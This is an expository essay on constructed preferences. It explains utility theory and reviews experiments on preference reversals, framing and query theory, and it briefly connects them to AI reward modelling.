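# Constructed preferences and the assumption of a hidden true utility function

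## What it means to measure a preference

A constructed preference is a preference that a person forms while answering a question, out of whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The term comes from behavioural decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose. From the late 1960s on, researchers in that field found that people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that a main theme of two decades of work was that people often form their preferences as they are being asked about them. Economists had assumed instead that each person already has a settled ranking of the options and reports it when asked.

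The disagreement now also matters to AI researchers. Several of their proposals treat what a person wants as a fixed but unknown quantity, a *reward function*, which a machine should infer from the person's words and actions. Judging these proposals requires some terms, mostly from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

Nora has two job offers. Offer A pays $64,000 a year and has an hour's commute each way. Offer B pays $56,000 and has a 20-minute commute. Simon and colleagues (2008) describe experiments with similar choices, in which participants first stated their preferences for separate features of a job, such as various salaries and commute lengths, and then chose between two similarly attractive offers.

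### Orderings and utility functions

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on such a ranking. The ranking is *complete* if, for every pair of options, the person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. It is *transitive* if, whenever the person wants A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they also want A at least as much as C.

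Completeness can fail even when Nora isn't confused. She may simply have no view on how $8,000 compares with 80 minutes a day, which is different from being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent, another $100 on offer A would tip her towards it, but if she has no view, the $100 may leave her just as undecided. For economists who equate preference with choice, an approach known as revealed preference theory, completeness follows automatically because Nora must eventually take one job or the other. Most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, she can sign a contract without ever having ranked the two jobs, and an observer who sees only the signature cannot tell whether she ranked them.

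Transitivity can fail too. Add an offer C, with $60,000 and a 40-minute commute, and suppose that Nora chooses by commute when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. She then prefers C to A and B to C, but A to B. The usual objection to such preferences is the *money pump*. Starting with A, Nora swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays $100 to swap B for A. She is back with A and has $100 less, and her preferences allow her to repeat the same trades.

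A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that more preferred options get higher numbers. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Nora's cycle rules one out, because the first option would need a higher number than the second, the second a higher number than the third, and the third a higher number than the first.

Suppose instead that she thinks it over, forgets about C, and ranks A above B and B above her present job. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. These numbers are *ordinal*, meaning they represent only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4, the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing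 the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order, but now the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much more Nora wants one job than another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed the method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. They offer Nora a choice between job B for certain and a lottery that gives her job A with probability p and otherwise leaves her in her present job. They then vary p until she is indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, job B has a value of 0.75 on a scale where her present job is 0 and job A is 1.

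The end points are set by convention, as on a thermometer. If Nora's present job were 1 and A were 5, B would be 4, and the scale would carry the same information. For the same reason, if Nora and a colleague both score a job at 0.75, it doesn't follow that they want it equally. One of them might find every option wonderful and the other might find them all barely tolerable.

This method takes for granted that Nora values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and then summed:

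EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible prizes and p₁, p₂ their probabilities. On Nora's scale an even chance of job A or no change has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should turn it down in favour of B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences among lotteries must be like for this arithmetic to fit them. They must meet four axioms:

- Completeness, now over lotteries as well as sure things.
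- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and the present job, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if Nora wants A at least as much as B, she also wants a lottery with A as one prize at least as much as the same lottery with B in A's place, whatever the other prize is.

Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

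The result holds only under a condition that people do not always meet. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so by independence, anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility.

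Even where the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that a utility function *can represent* Nora's preferences, not that she has a number stored in her head. Similarly, a planner may accurately model commuters as minimising travel time even if no commuter ever adds up the minutes. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes psychological realists, who take utility to be something in the mind, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who take it to be only a convenient summary of preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views. Part of its appeal is that it allows someone else to work out a person's precise utilities from choices between pairs, since, as Buchak points out, people may not be able to find them by introspection. But the theorem takes a set of preferences as its input, and someone has to obtain those first.

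### Ways of asking

*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference. The *response mode* is the form the answer must take. A researcher could ask Nora to choose between the offers, to rate each out of ten, or to name the salary at which job B would be exactly as good as job A. Psychologists call the last method *matching*. A matching answer implies a choice. Job B actually pays $56,000, so Nora should choose A if she names $58,000 and B if she names $53,000.

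Suppose she says $53,000 and then chooses A. The two procedures rank the same two jobs in opposite orders, which violates *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. The best-studied violation is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) explains the requirement by comparison with physical measurement. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance, which resembles choice, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, which resembles matching. The two instruments agree because each object has a definite mass before anyone weighs it. If they disagreed, a physicist would suspect one instrument and check it against a standard weight. Nobody has such a standard for Nora's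 preferences, so when her choice conflicts with her matching answer, the two answers alone don't show whether either is wrong.

*Description invariance* similarly requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference ordering. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) describes an earlier study in which respondents saw figures for two lung cancer treatments. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, but 22 are alive after five years. Among respondents who read the figures as numbers of survivors, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

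Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms assume both kinds of invariance without stating either. Writing "A is preferred to B" presupposes that the statement has the same truth value however someone words the options or poses the question. Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists usually leave this assumption unstated because it seems so basic. They also noted that many theorists had given up independence in the face of contrary evidence, and some had given up transitivity, but all accepted invariance. A theorist who drops independence can still fit a more general formula to a person's ranking, but if the ranking itself depends on how the question is asked, there is no single ranking to fit.

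### Noise

People also waver. Nora might choose A on Monday and B on Thursday, though the offers haven't changed, and still have a ranking. *Random utility* models allow for this by assuming that each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance that varies from one choice to the next, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the underlying idea in the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned it into a practical tool for economics, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce.

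In the most widely used version, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, or the logistic choice rule. The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that Nora chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. With equal utilities she would choose each option half the time, and with a difference of 3 she would choose A about 95% of the time. The amount of noise sets the unit of utility, so these utilities are not on the 0-to-1 scale that Nora's lotteries produced.

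Analysts mostly use the formula in reverse. If job A is chosen 73 times in 100, they infer that its utility is about 1 higher than the alternative's. But the same 73% could come from one person who wavers or from 100 people who never waver, 73 of whom want job A. The formula fits both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. McFadden's own account starts from a distribution of tastes, which is closer to the second case.

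Noise of this kind cannot explain every inconsistency. Under the logistic rule, a person chooses the option with the higher utility more than half the time, so repeated questions should reveal the true ranking. If Nora chose A seven times in ten, while her matching answers favoured B seven times in ten, no single pair of utilities would fit both sets of answers. Someone who still believed in a fixed ranking would have to add a bias to the model that pushes answers in a constant direction for each way of asking. Tversky and Kahneman thought the observed departures from rational choice were "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

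### Three umpires

Slovic opens his article with a 1990 passage in which Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler borrow an old exchange among three baseball umpires about how they "call" each pitch a ball or a strike. One says, "I call them as I see them." Tversky and Thaler use his answer to illustrate the view that people's values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. On this view, Nora has a ranking of the two jobs, and her report of it may be inaccurate.

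Another umpire claims to call pitches as they are. On the corresponding view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. Nora's answer is then correct, and the only task is to record it.

The last umpire says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, Nora has no ranking of A and B until something makes her form one, and a different question might have led her to a different ranking. Tversky and Thaler judged that research on preference reversals fitted this view best.

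Telling the umpires apart by experiment is harder than the joke suggests. Consistent answers are compatible with the last umpire's view, because someone who constructs a preference the same way every time will answer as consistently as someone who recalls a stored one. The umpire who calls them as he sees them admits to error, so inconsistent answers don't refute his view either, and a sufficiently elaborate account of error can explain many kinds of inconsistency. The random utility model fits his view because it has a fixed quantity, an imperfect report of it, and a rule that connects the two.

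Engineers now use the same logistic rule to train language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Other researchers have designed machines that would act on a person's reward function while still learning what it is. Which of the three umpires' views do these systems rely on?

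## Experiments in which the way of asking changes the preference

Much of the evidence for the last umpire's view comes from experiments with simple bets. Researchers can describe a bet completely in a few numbers, ask about it in several ways, and pay people according to their answers. If procedure invariance holds, people should rank the bets in the same order whether they choose between them or price them.

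### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein began by studying which features of a bet people respond to. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968), they used bets such as a 30% chance of winning $16 with a 70% chance of losing $4. Participants' answers depended mainly on the probabilities when they rated how attractive a bet was or chose between two bets, but mainly on the amounts of money when they named a price, such as the most they would pay to play the bet or the least they would accept for a ticket to it. Prices depended more on the amount to win if participants liked the bet, and more on the amount to lose if they disliked it.

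Slovic and Lichtenstein attribute this to *anchoring and adjustment*. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, but usually not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, because people can compare one probability with the other and one prize with the other.

If that was right, it should be possible to design two bets so that people would choose one but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same *expected value*, the average winnings per play over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2,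 for an expected value of $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices between such bets and about an hour later named a minimum selling price for each bet. They chose the long shot about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, by asking more for the long shot. Prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below expected value, and prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above it. The students were not close to indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and their ratings for choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

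In a second experiment, students stated the most they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. Increasing the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's raised the price people put on the long shot but didn't change how often they chose it. Increasing the long shot's possible loss led people to choose the safer bet more often but didn't change prices. Reversals were less common than with selling prices. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, which allows no reversals with selling prices but some with buying prices, because paying for a bet lowers every amount the buyer can end up with.

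Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could explain the reversals. Their model assumed that a person truly prefers one bet and sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. In the first experiment, the long shot received the higher price 88% of the time. Random errors pull such a figure towards 50%, so under the model at least 88% of the true preferences must have favoured the long shot. Yet students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, so under the model they must have been choosing almost at random. Random choices would be unrelated to prices, but students priced the safer bet higher in 17% of the cases where they had chosen it and in only 6% of the cases where they had not. The model's equations had no real solution in any of the experiments. Someone who believes that people have fixed rankings would have to attribute the reversals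 to a bias in the pricing instead.

In the last experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic took more care to get considered answers. Fourteen students played for real money, answered every question three times, and heard their first two answers before giving a final one. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic also circulated a transcript of an interview with a student who had preferred a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points to an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points all three times. The bets carried possible losses of 100 and 150 points, respectively. In the final round he priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400.

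Those answers would make him a money pump, even though he has compared only two bets. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet that he prefers, and then buy the safer bet from him for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how the money pump works. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. Another student said he had valued the long shot differently when pricing it because "it wasn't being compared with something".

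### The same bets in a casino

Students playing for points might not behave like gamblers risking their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 players completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven players worked as dealers in the city, and others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

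One pair of bets was as follows:

- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. Expected value: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Expected value: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips.

Players first chose between the bets in each pair and played the ones they had chosen. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the smallest number of chips for which they would sell each. The dealer spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered; if not, the player had to play it. A player gains nothing by exaggerating, because the stated price affects whether the sale happens but not what the dealer pays. Someone who thinks a bet is worth 9 chips and asks for 15 loses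 the chance to sell at 10 or 12.

According to Slovic, players chose the two bets above about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was much rarer, at 25 out of 255.

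Those figures could also arise if players asked high prices out of a habit of haggling, or because they wanted to keep the bets and play them. Lichtenstein and Slovic had therefore included a mirror image of each pair, with the wins and losses exchanged, to create bets that most people would pay to avoid. Anchoring predicts the opposite reversal for these bets. A player who starts from the large possible loss will pay too much to get rid of the long shot, even after choosing it over the safer bet. Haggling or a taste for playing would make that result less likely. Players chose the unfavourable long shot 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they then placed a higher value on the safer bet. This test is weaker than the one with favourable bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly because the player had priced one bet as good and the other as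 bad.

They concluded that the source of the bias was "cognitive, not motivational", but the stakes were too small to settle that. Players could set the value of a chip at anything from 5 cents to $5. In 32 of the 53 games they chose 5 cents, so a bet worth 9 chips was worth 45 cents.

### The economists' attempt to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments designed, by their own account, to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws that would make reversals irrelevant to economic theory. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly, so economists ran the new sessions. Grether and Plott also strengthened the incentives, allowed participants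 to say they were indifferent, and controlled for bargaining habits, the order of the tasks and the effect of money participants had already won.

Reversals remained common. Grether and Plott recognised that this was worse for economics than a failure of transitivity, and wrote that it suggested "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

Slovic describes later attempts to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the face value of the prizes and gave the two bets in a pair different expected values, so that a careless answer would cost more. They still found a substantial proportion of reversals. Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but the reversals persisted. Experimenters eliminated them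 only later, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Other economists accepted the data and looked for an assumption they could give up. Some proposed dropping transitivity. Others pointed out that the pricing game is itself a lottery, since a random offer decides what the player gets. Naming one's true value in such a game is guaranteed to be the best policy only if one's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which many people violate in Allais's example. Someone who violates it could have a stable ranking of the bets and still name prices that conflict with that ranking.

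### Separating a cycle from a failure of invariance

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, set out to discover which assumption fails. Call the safer bet H, for its high probability of winning, and the long shot L. Let C(H) and C(L) be the prices that a person puts on them, and write ≻ for "is preferred to" and ~ for "is exactly as good as". Someone who reverses chooses H over L but gives L the higher price:

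H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H)

Now suppose that procedure invariance holds. A person who prices a bet at $5 should then be indifferent between the bet and $5 when offered a choice, so H ~ C(H) and L ~ C(L). People also prefer more money to less. Putting these together gives

C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) ≻ C(H)

The chain begins and ends with C(H), so it is a cycle. A reversal therefore implies that the person's preferences are intransitive, or that procedure invariance fails, or both. If the preferences form a cycle, the prices may be accurate reports of them. If invariance fails, the prices could disagree with choices in two ways. A person *overprices* L if they would rather have the sum C(L) than L, and *underprices* H if they would rather have H than the sum C(H).

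The usual experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because it never asks anyone to choose between a bet and a sum of money. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a cash amount, X, and had participants choose between X and each bet. They then analysed the reversals in which X happened to lie between the person's two prices. Suppose that someone chooses H over L but prices H at $3 and L at $6, and that X is $3.50. The two further choices can come out in four ways:

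| Choice between L and $3.50 | Choice between H and $3.50 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| L | $3.50 | Intransitive: H over L, L over $3.50, $3.50 over H |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | L overpriced |
| L | H | H underpriced |
| $3.50 | H | L overpriced and H underpriced |

A person who chooses $3.50 both times makes three consistent choices, ranking $3.50 above H and H above L. Those choices conflict with the $6 price they put on L, a bet they would give up for $3.50.

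Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals that the researchers could diagnose were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the diagnosed reversals. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990) reached a similar conclusion with a somewhat different method.

A theory that drops transitivity and keeps invariance can thus account for about one reversal in ten. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also rejected explanations based on the independence axiom, partly because of a new experiment without gambles. They asked people to choose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, and to state what immediate payment would be worth as much as each. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and put the higher price on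 the later one 75% of the time, and more than half of the responses were reversals. Independence concerns preferences among lotteries, so violations of it cannot explain reversals between certain payments.

Slovic warns against taking "overpricing" to mean that the choice is correct and the price is mistaken, though the word suggests this.

### Why prices favour the long shot

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman preferred an explanation called *scale compatibility*, which holds that a feature of an option carries more weight when people must answer in the same units. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the size of the prize matters more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets. Converting a probability into dollars takes mental effort, which adds error and reduces the probability's influence. Asking for a dollar figure also draws attention to the dollar figures in the bet.

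Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by comparing pairs of bets with money prizes to pairs with other prizes, such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. If reversals happen because prices and prizes are both in dollars, they should be less common when the prizes are not. The rate of reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with the others. Compatibility thus seems to cause a good part of the effect, though the remaining reversals need another explanation.

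Schkade and Johnson (1989) found further evidence by measuring how long people looked at each part of a bet, which they uncovered with a mouse on a computer screen. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing the bets than when choosing between them. The difference was small among people whose preferences did not reverse.

In *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force's research office, Tversky describes a related study of predictions rather than preferences. Participants saw the 1986 market value, in dollars, of 12 large companies and each company's rank by profits in 1987. Half of them predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value that year. Those who answered in dollars gave the 1986 dollar figure twice as much weight as those who answered in ranks. As a result,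 the two groups' predictions often put the same pair of companies in opposite orders.

This is good evidence for compatibility, but it complicates the case for constructed preferences. The companies had a definite market value in 1987, yet the way of asking still changed how people ranked them, so the same mechanism could distort how people report an existing preference. Tversky also concedes that psychologists have no formal definition of compatibility and no independent way to measure it. The match is obvious when both the information and the answer are in dollars, but in less obvious cases a researcher might be tempted to infer compatibility from the effect it is supposed to explain.

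### The more important attribute

In 1975, Slovic had found another difference between ways of asking. Participants in his experiments adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, or two baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had made equal. They tended to choose whichever option was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist, although their choices should have split about evenly if they had been indifferent.

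About a decade later, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic generalised this result into the *prominence hypothesis*, which holds that the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. Their best-known test of it compares two road safety programmes. Programme X saves more lives than Programme Y, but it costs more, both in total ($55 million) and per life saved. When respondents had to choose between the two, 67% chose X.

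Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. A respondent who put the cost of X at $40 million, for example, should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least 63 people in every 100 would have chosen X and given a matching answer that favoured Y.

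The proposed explanation is that the tasks call for different kinds of thinking. To choose, a person can decide which attribute matters most and take the option that does better on it. This is easy, and "it saves more lives" is a reason they can give to others. To fill in a missing cost, a person has to decide how many millions a life is worth, and they can't work that out just from believing that lives matter more than money.

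Tversky, Sattath and Slovic expressed the idea in models of *contingent weighting*, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the response mode. For an option with two attributes, x and y, the simplest version is

V(x, y) = a·f(x) + b·g(y)

Here f(x) and g(y) stand for how good the option is on each attribute, and a and b are their weights. An ordinary utility function of this form has one pair of weights, while a contingent weighting model has one pair for choice and another for matching. If x is the more important attribute, a/b is larger in choice than in matching.

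In the earlier case, Nora named $53,000 as the salary at which job B would equal job A, and then chose A. Her matching answer values a commute that is 40 minutes shorter at $11,000 a year, or $275 a minute. But by choosing A, she declined to give up $8,000 a year for the same 40 minutes, which implies a value of at most $200 a minute. No single trade-off between salary and time fits both answers. Contingent weighting can account for both if salary is the more important attribute to her, because it then counts for more when she chooses than when she matches.

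Scale compatibility would push Nora's answers in the opposite direction. Her matching answer is in dollars, so salary should count for more in matching. With bets, prominence and compatibility both contribute to the same reversal. The probability of winning is plausibly the more important attribute, which favours the safer bet in choice, while pricing in dollars gives more weight to the prizes, which favours the long shot. This may be why bets produce such high rates of reversal. If the weights in the formula can change with every response mode, some set of weights will fit almost any disagreement between two procedures, so the theory can be tested only where prominence or compatibility predicts the direction of the change in advance.

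Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) found that contingent weighting did not fit their data on ratings and prices. They proposed that the response mode changes how people combine probability and payoff, not how much weight each receives. Under certain conditions, their participants' ratings fitted a rule that adds the subjective probability of winning to the utility of the prize, while prices fitted a rule that multiplies them. These rules can rank the same two bets differently. For example, if a safer bet has a probability of 0.9 and a prize with a utility of 0.2, and a long shot has 0.25 and 0.8, adding ranks the safer bet higher (1.10 to 1.05), while multiplying ranks the long shot higher (0.20 to 0.18).

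This dispute bears on whether anything stable underlies people's preferences. Mellers and colleagues propose that people use the same subjective probabilities and utilities in both tasks. If they are right, people have settled values for the prizes and construct only their overall ranking of the bets.

### Bets, jobs and familiar things

Lichtenstein and Slovic, who discovered preference reversals, at first thought that people had underlying values but could express them inaccurately. In the casino report, they wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information may force people into strategies that "do an injustice" to those values. By 1990, Tversky was telling the Air Force that people often construct their preferences. Later experiments had made the earlier view harder to defend, though they had not refuted it. Reversals persisted despite monetary incentives, instruction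 and repetition, and nobody had found a reason to treat either choices or prices as the accurate measure of people's values.

The high rates of reversal also depend on the choice of bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs to produce reversals, matching the expected values but making one bet much more likely to win and giving the other a much larger prize. In their second experiment, 40 of 66 students reversed on the pair that produced the most reversals. People would be unlikely to reverse between a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of $4. Even Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman assumed in their derivation that people consistently prefer more money to less.

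Slovic limits the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments. Few people, for example, have ever set a selling price for a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips. But someone who has drunk both coffee and tea every day for years may well have a ranking of the two that stays the same under any reasonable way of asking, and these experiments give no reason to doubt this.

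Some evidence in Tversky's report suggests that answers can be quite stable, even on less familiar matters, as long as the response mode stays the same. He and Dale Griffin asked 60 Stanford students to predict which of two statements they would pick on various social and political questions. When the students answered the questions a couple of months later, 87% of their predictions were right. Tversky and Griffin had also asked 24 colleagues who were deciding between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average the colleagues gave their favourite a 66% chance, yet 23 of the 24 took it. The colleagues were predicting a choice and did not have to put a price on either job.

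## How a preference is put together on the spot

Prominence and scale compatibility each describe only part of how a person gets from a question to an answer. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of the whole process, which differ in what they assume the person already has before being asked.

### Choosing a way to choose

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information. Instead, people construct preferences using strategies that depend on the task. Payne, Bettman and Eric Johnson had set out this approach in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). On their account, a person first assesses the problem, including how many options there are and how much time is left. The person then picks a strategy by weighing effort against accuracy, applies it, and chooses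 the option that comes out best.

Suppose Nora reconsiders offer C and also looks at how much holiday each job includes. She scores every attribute out of ten (in brackets below) and gives salary a weight of 4 and the other two a weight of 3 each.

| Offer | Salary (weight 4) | Commute (weight 3) | Holiday (weight 3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $64,000 (10) | 60 minutes (2) | 15 days (3) | 55 |
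| B | $56,000 (4) | 20 minutes (8) | 20 days (6) | 58 |
| C | $60,000 (7) | 40 minutes (5) | 25 days (9) | 70 |

Which job she takes depends on her strategy:

- Weighted adding: she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Offer C wins with 70 points.
- Lexicographic choice: she takes the option that is best on the most important attribute and looks at other attributes only to break a tie. Offer A wins on salary.
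- Elimination by aspects: she goes through the attributes in order of importance and drops any option that misses a minimum. All three offers pay at least $55,000, but only B has a commute of under half an hour, so B wins.

Comparing three jobs on three attributes by weighted adding takes nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. Lexicographic choice takes only two comparisons of salaries. The difference grows with the number of options, so we would expect people to use shortcuts more when they have more to choose from. Payne found this in a 1976 experiment on choosing apartments. People with two apartments tended to weigh up both, while people with six or twelve quickly eliminated some based on partial information.

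Nora's scores and weights stayed the same throughout, so someone who believes in a hidden utility function could call the weighted sum her true utility and the other two strategies shortcuts that sometimes miss it. Payne and his colleagues came close to this view, since they measured a strategy's accuracy by comparing its choices with those of weighted adding. Their account assumes that a person's goals, such as choosing well without too much effort, and knowledge of the options are stable. It supports the last umpire's view only if Nora has no settled weights either. The experiments on prominence give some reason to doubt that her weights are settled, because participants' weights seemed to change with the response mode.

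### Recalling reasons in order

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, propose that people work out what they want from whatever they can recall at the time. A homeowner setting a selling price, for example, breaks the question into smaller ones, usually without noticing. She first asks herself what is good about the house, then what is wrong with it, whereas a buyer may start with the drawbacks. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the competing reasons harder to recall. Memory researchers call this *interference*, and it also occurs when hearing your old phone number keeps you from remembering the new one. The owner ends up with more good points in mind than the buyer does, and names a higher price. Weber, Johnson and their colleagues call this account *query theory*.

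In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) tested this idea on people's willingness to wait. People usually demand a lot to delay something they could have now, but give up much less to get something sooner. The researchers told half of 176 volunteers that they might receive a $50 gift certificate that day and could choose a larger one in three months instead. They told the others that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months and could choose a smaller one that day instead. Before choosing, the volunteers typed out their thoughts. The first group tended to list reasons for having the certificate now before reasons for waiting. Reasons for having it now made up 39% of their thoughts, compared with 28% in the second group.

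The volunteers might have listed those thoughts to justify a decision they had already made. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 112 new participants which reasons to list first. Half listed them in the order that had come naturally to people in the same position, and half in the opposite order. The researchers measured patience with an annual discount factor,

d = (x₁/x₂)^(1/t)

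where x₁ is the amount today that a person finds as good as x₂ in t years. A factor of 1 means that a person loses nothing by waiting. Three months is a quarter of a year, so taking the fourth root of d gives the value today of $1 in three months. The table shows the average factors and what they imply for $100:

| Order of reasons | Could wait for more | Could take less now |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.28 ($73) | 0.63 ($89) |
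| Reversed | 0.41 ($80) | 0.48 ($83) |

Reversing the order reduced the gap from $16 to $3, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the order of reasons affects the answer, because the researchers set the order themselves. But the gap did not change direction, as it might have if order explained all of it. Weber and colleagues suggest that participants had already started thinking of reasons in the natural order before the instructions took effect.

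It is less certain that interference in memory is the cause. In a third experiment, people who could wait for more were quicker to recognise reasons for having the certificate now, and people who could take less now were quicker to recognise reasons for waiting. But they did this task after choosing, so the choice itself may have brought those reasons to mind. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply find it hard to switch from one kind of reason to the other. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011) extended the approach to losses. The researchers were trying to explain why delay affects gains and losses differently, and this difference also disappeared when people considered the options in the reverse order.

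In a study that Weber and Johnson describe, the marketing researcher Stephen Hoch asked people for reasons for and against buying a product. Those who gave the reasons in favor first were more likely to predict that they would buy it, although everyone gave both. When Hoch left some time between the reasons and the prediction, the second set of reasons had more influence, so the advantage of going first seems to be brief.

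Query theory assumes that people's memories are largely stable but their access to them varies. On this view, people have the same experiences to draw on each time they construct a preference, so they don't build it from nothing. But answering a question can also change memory. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

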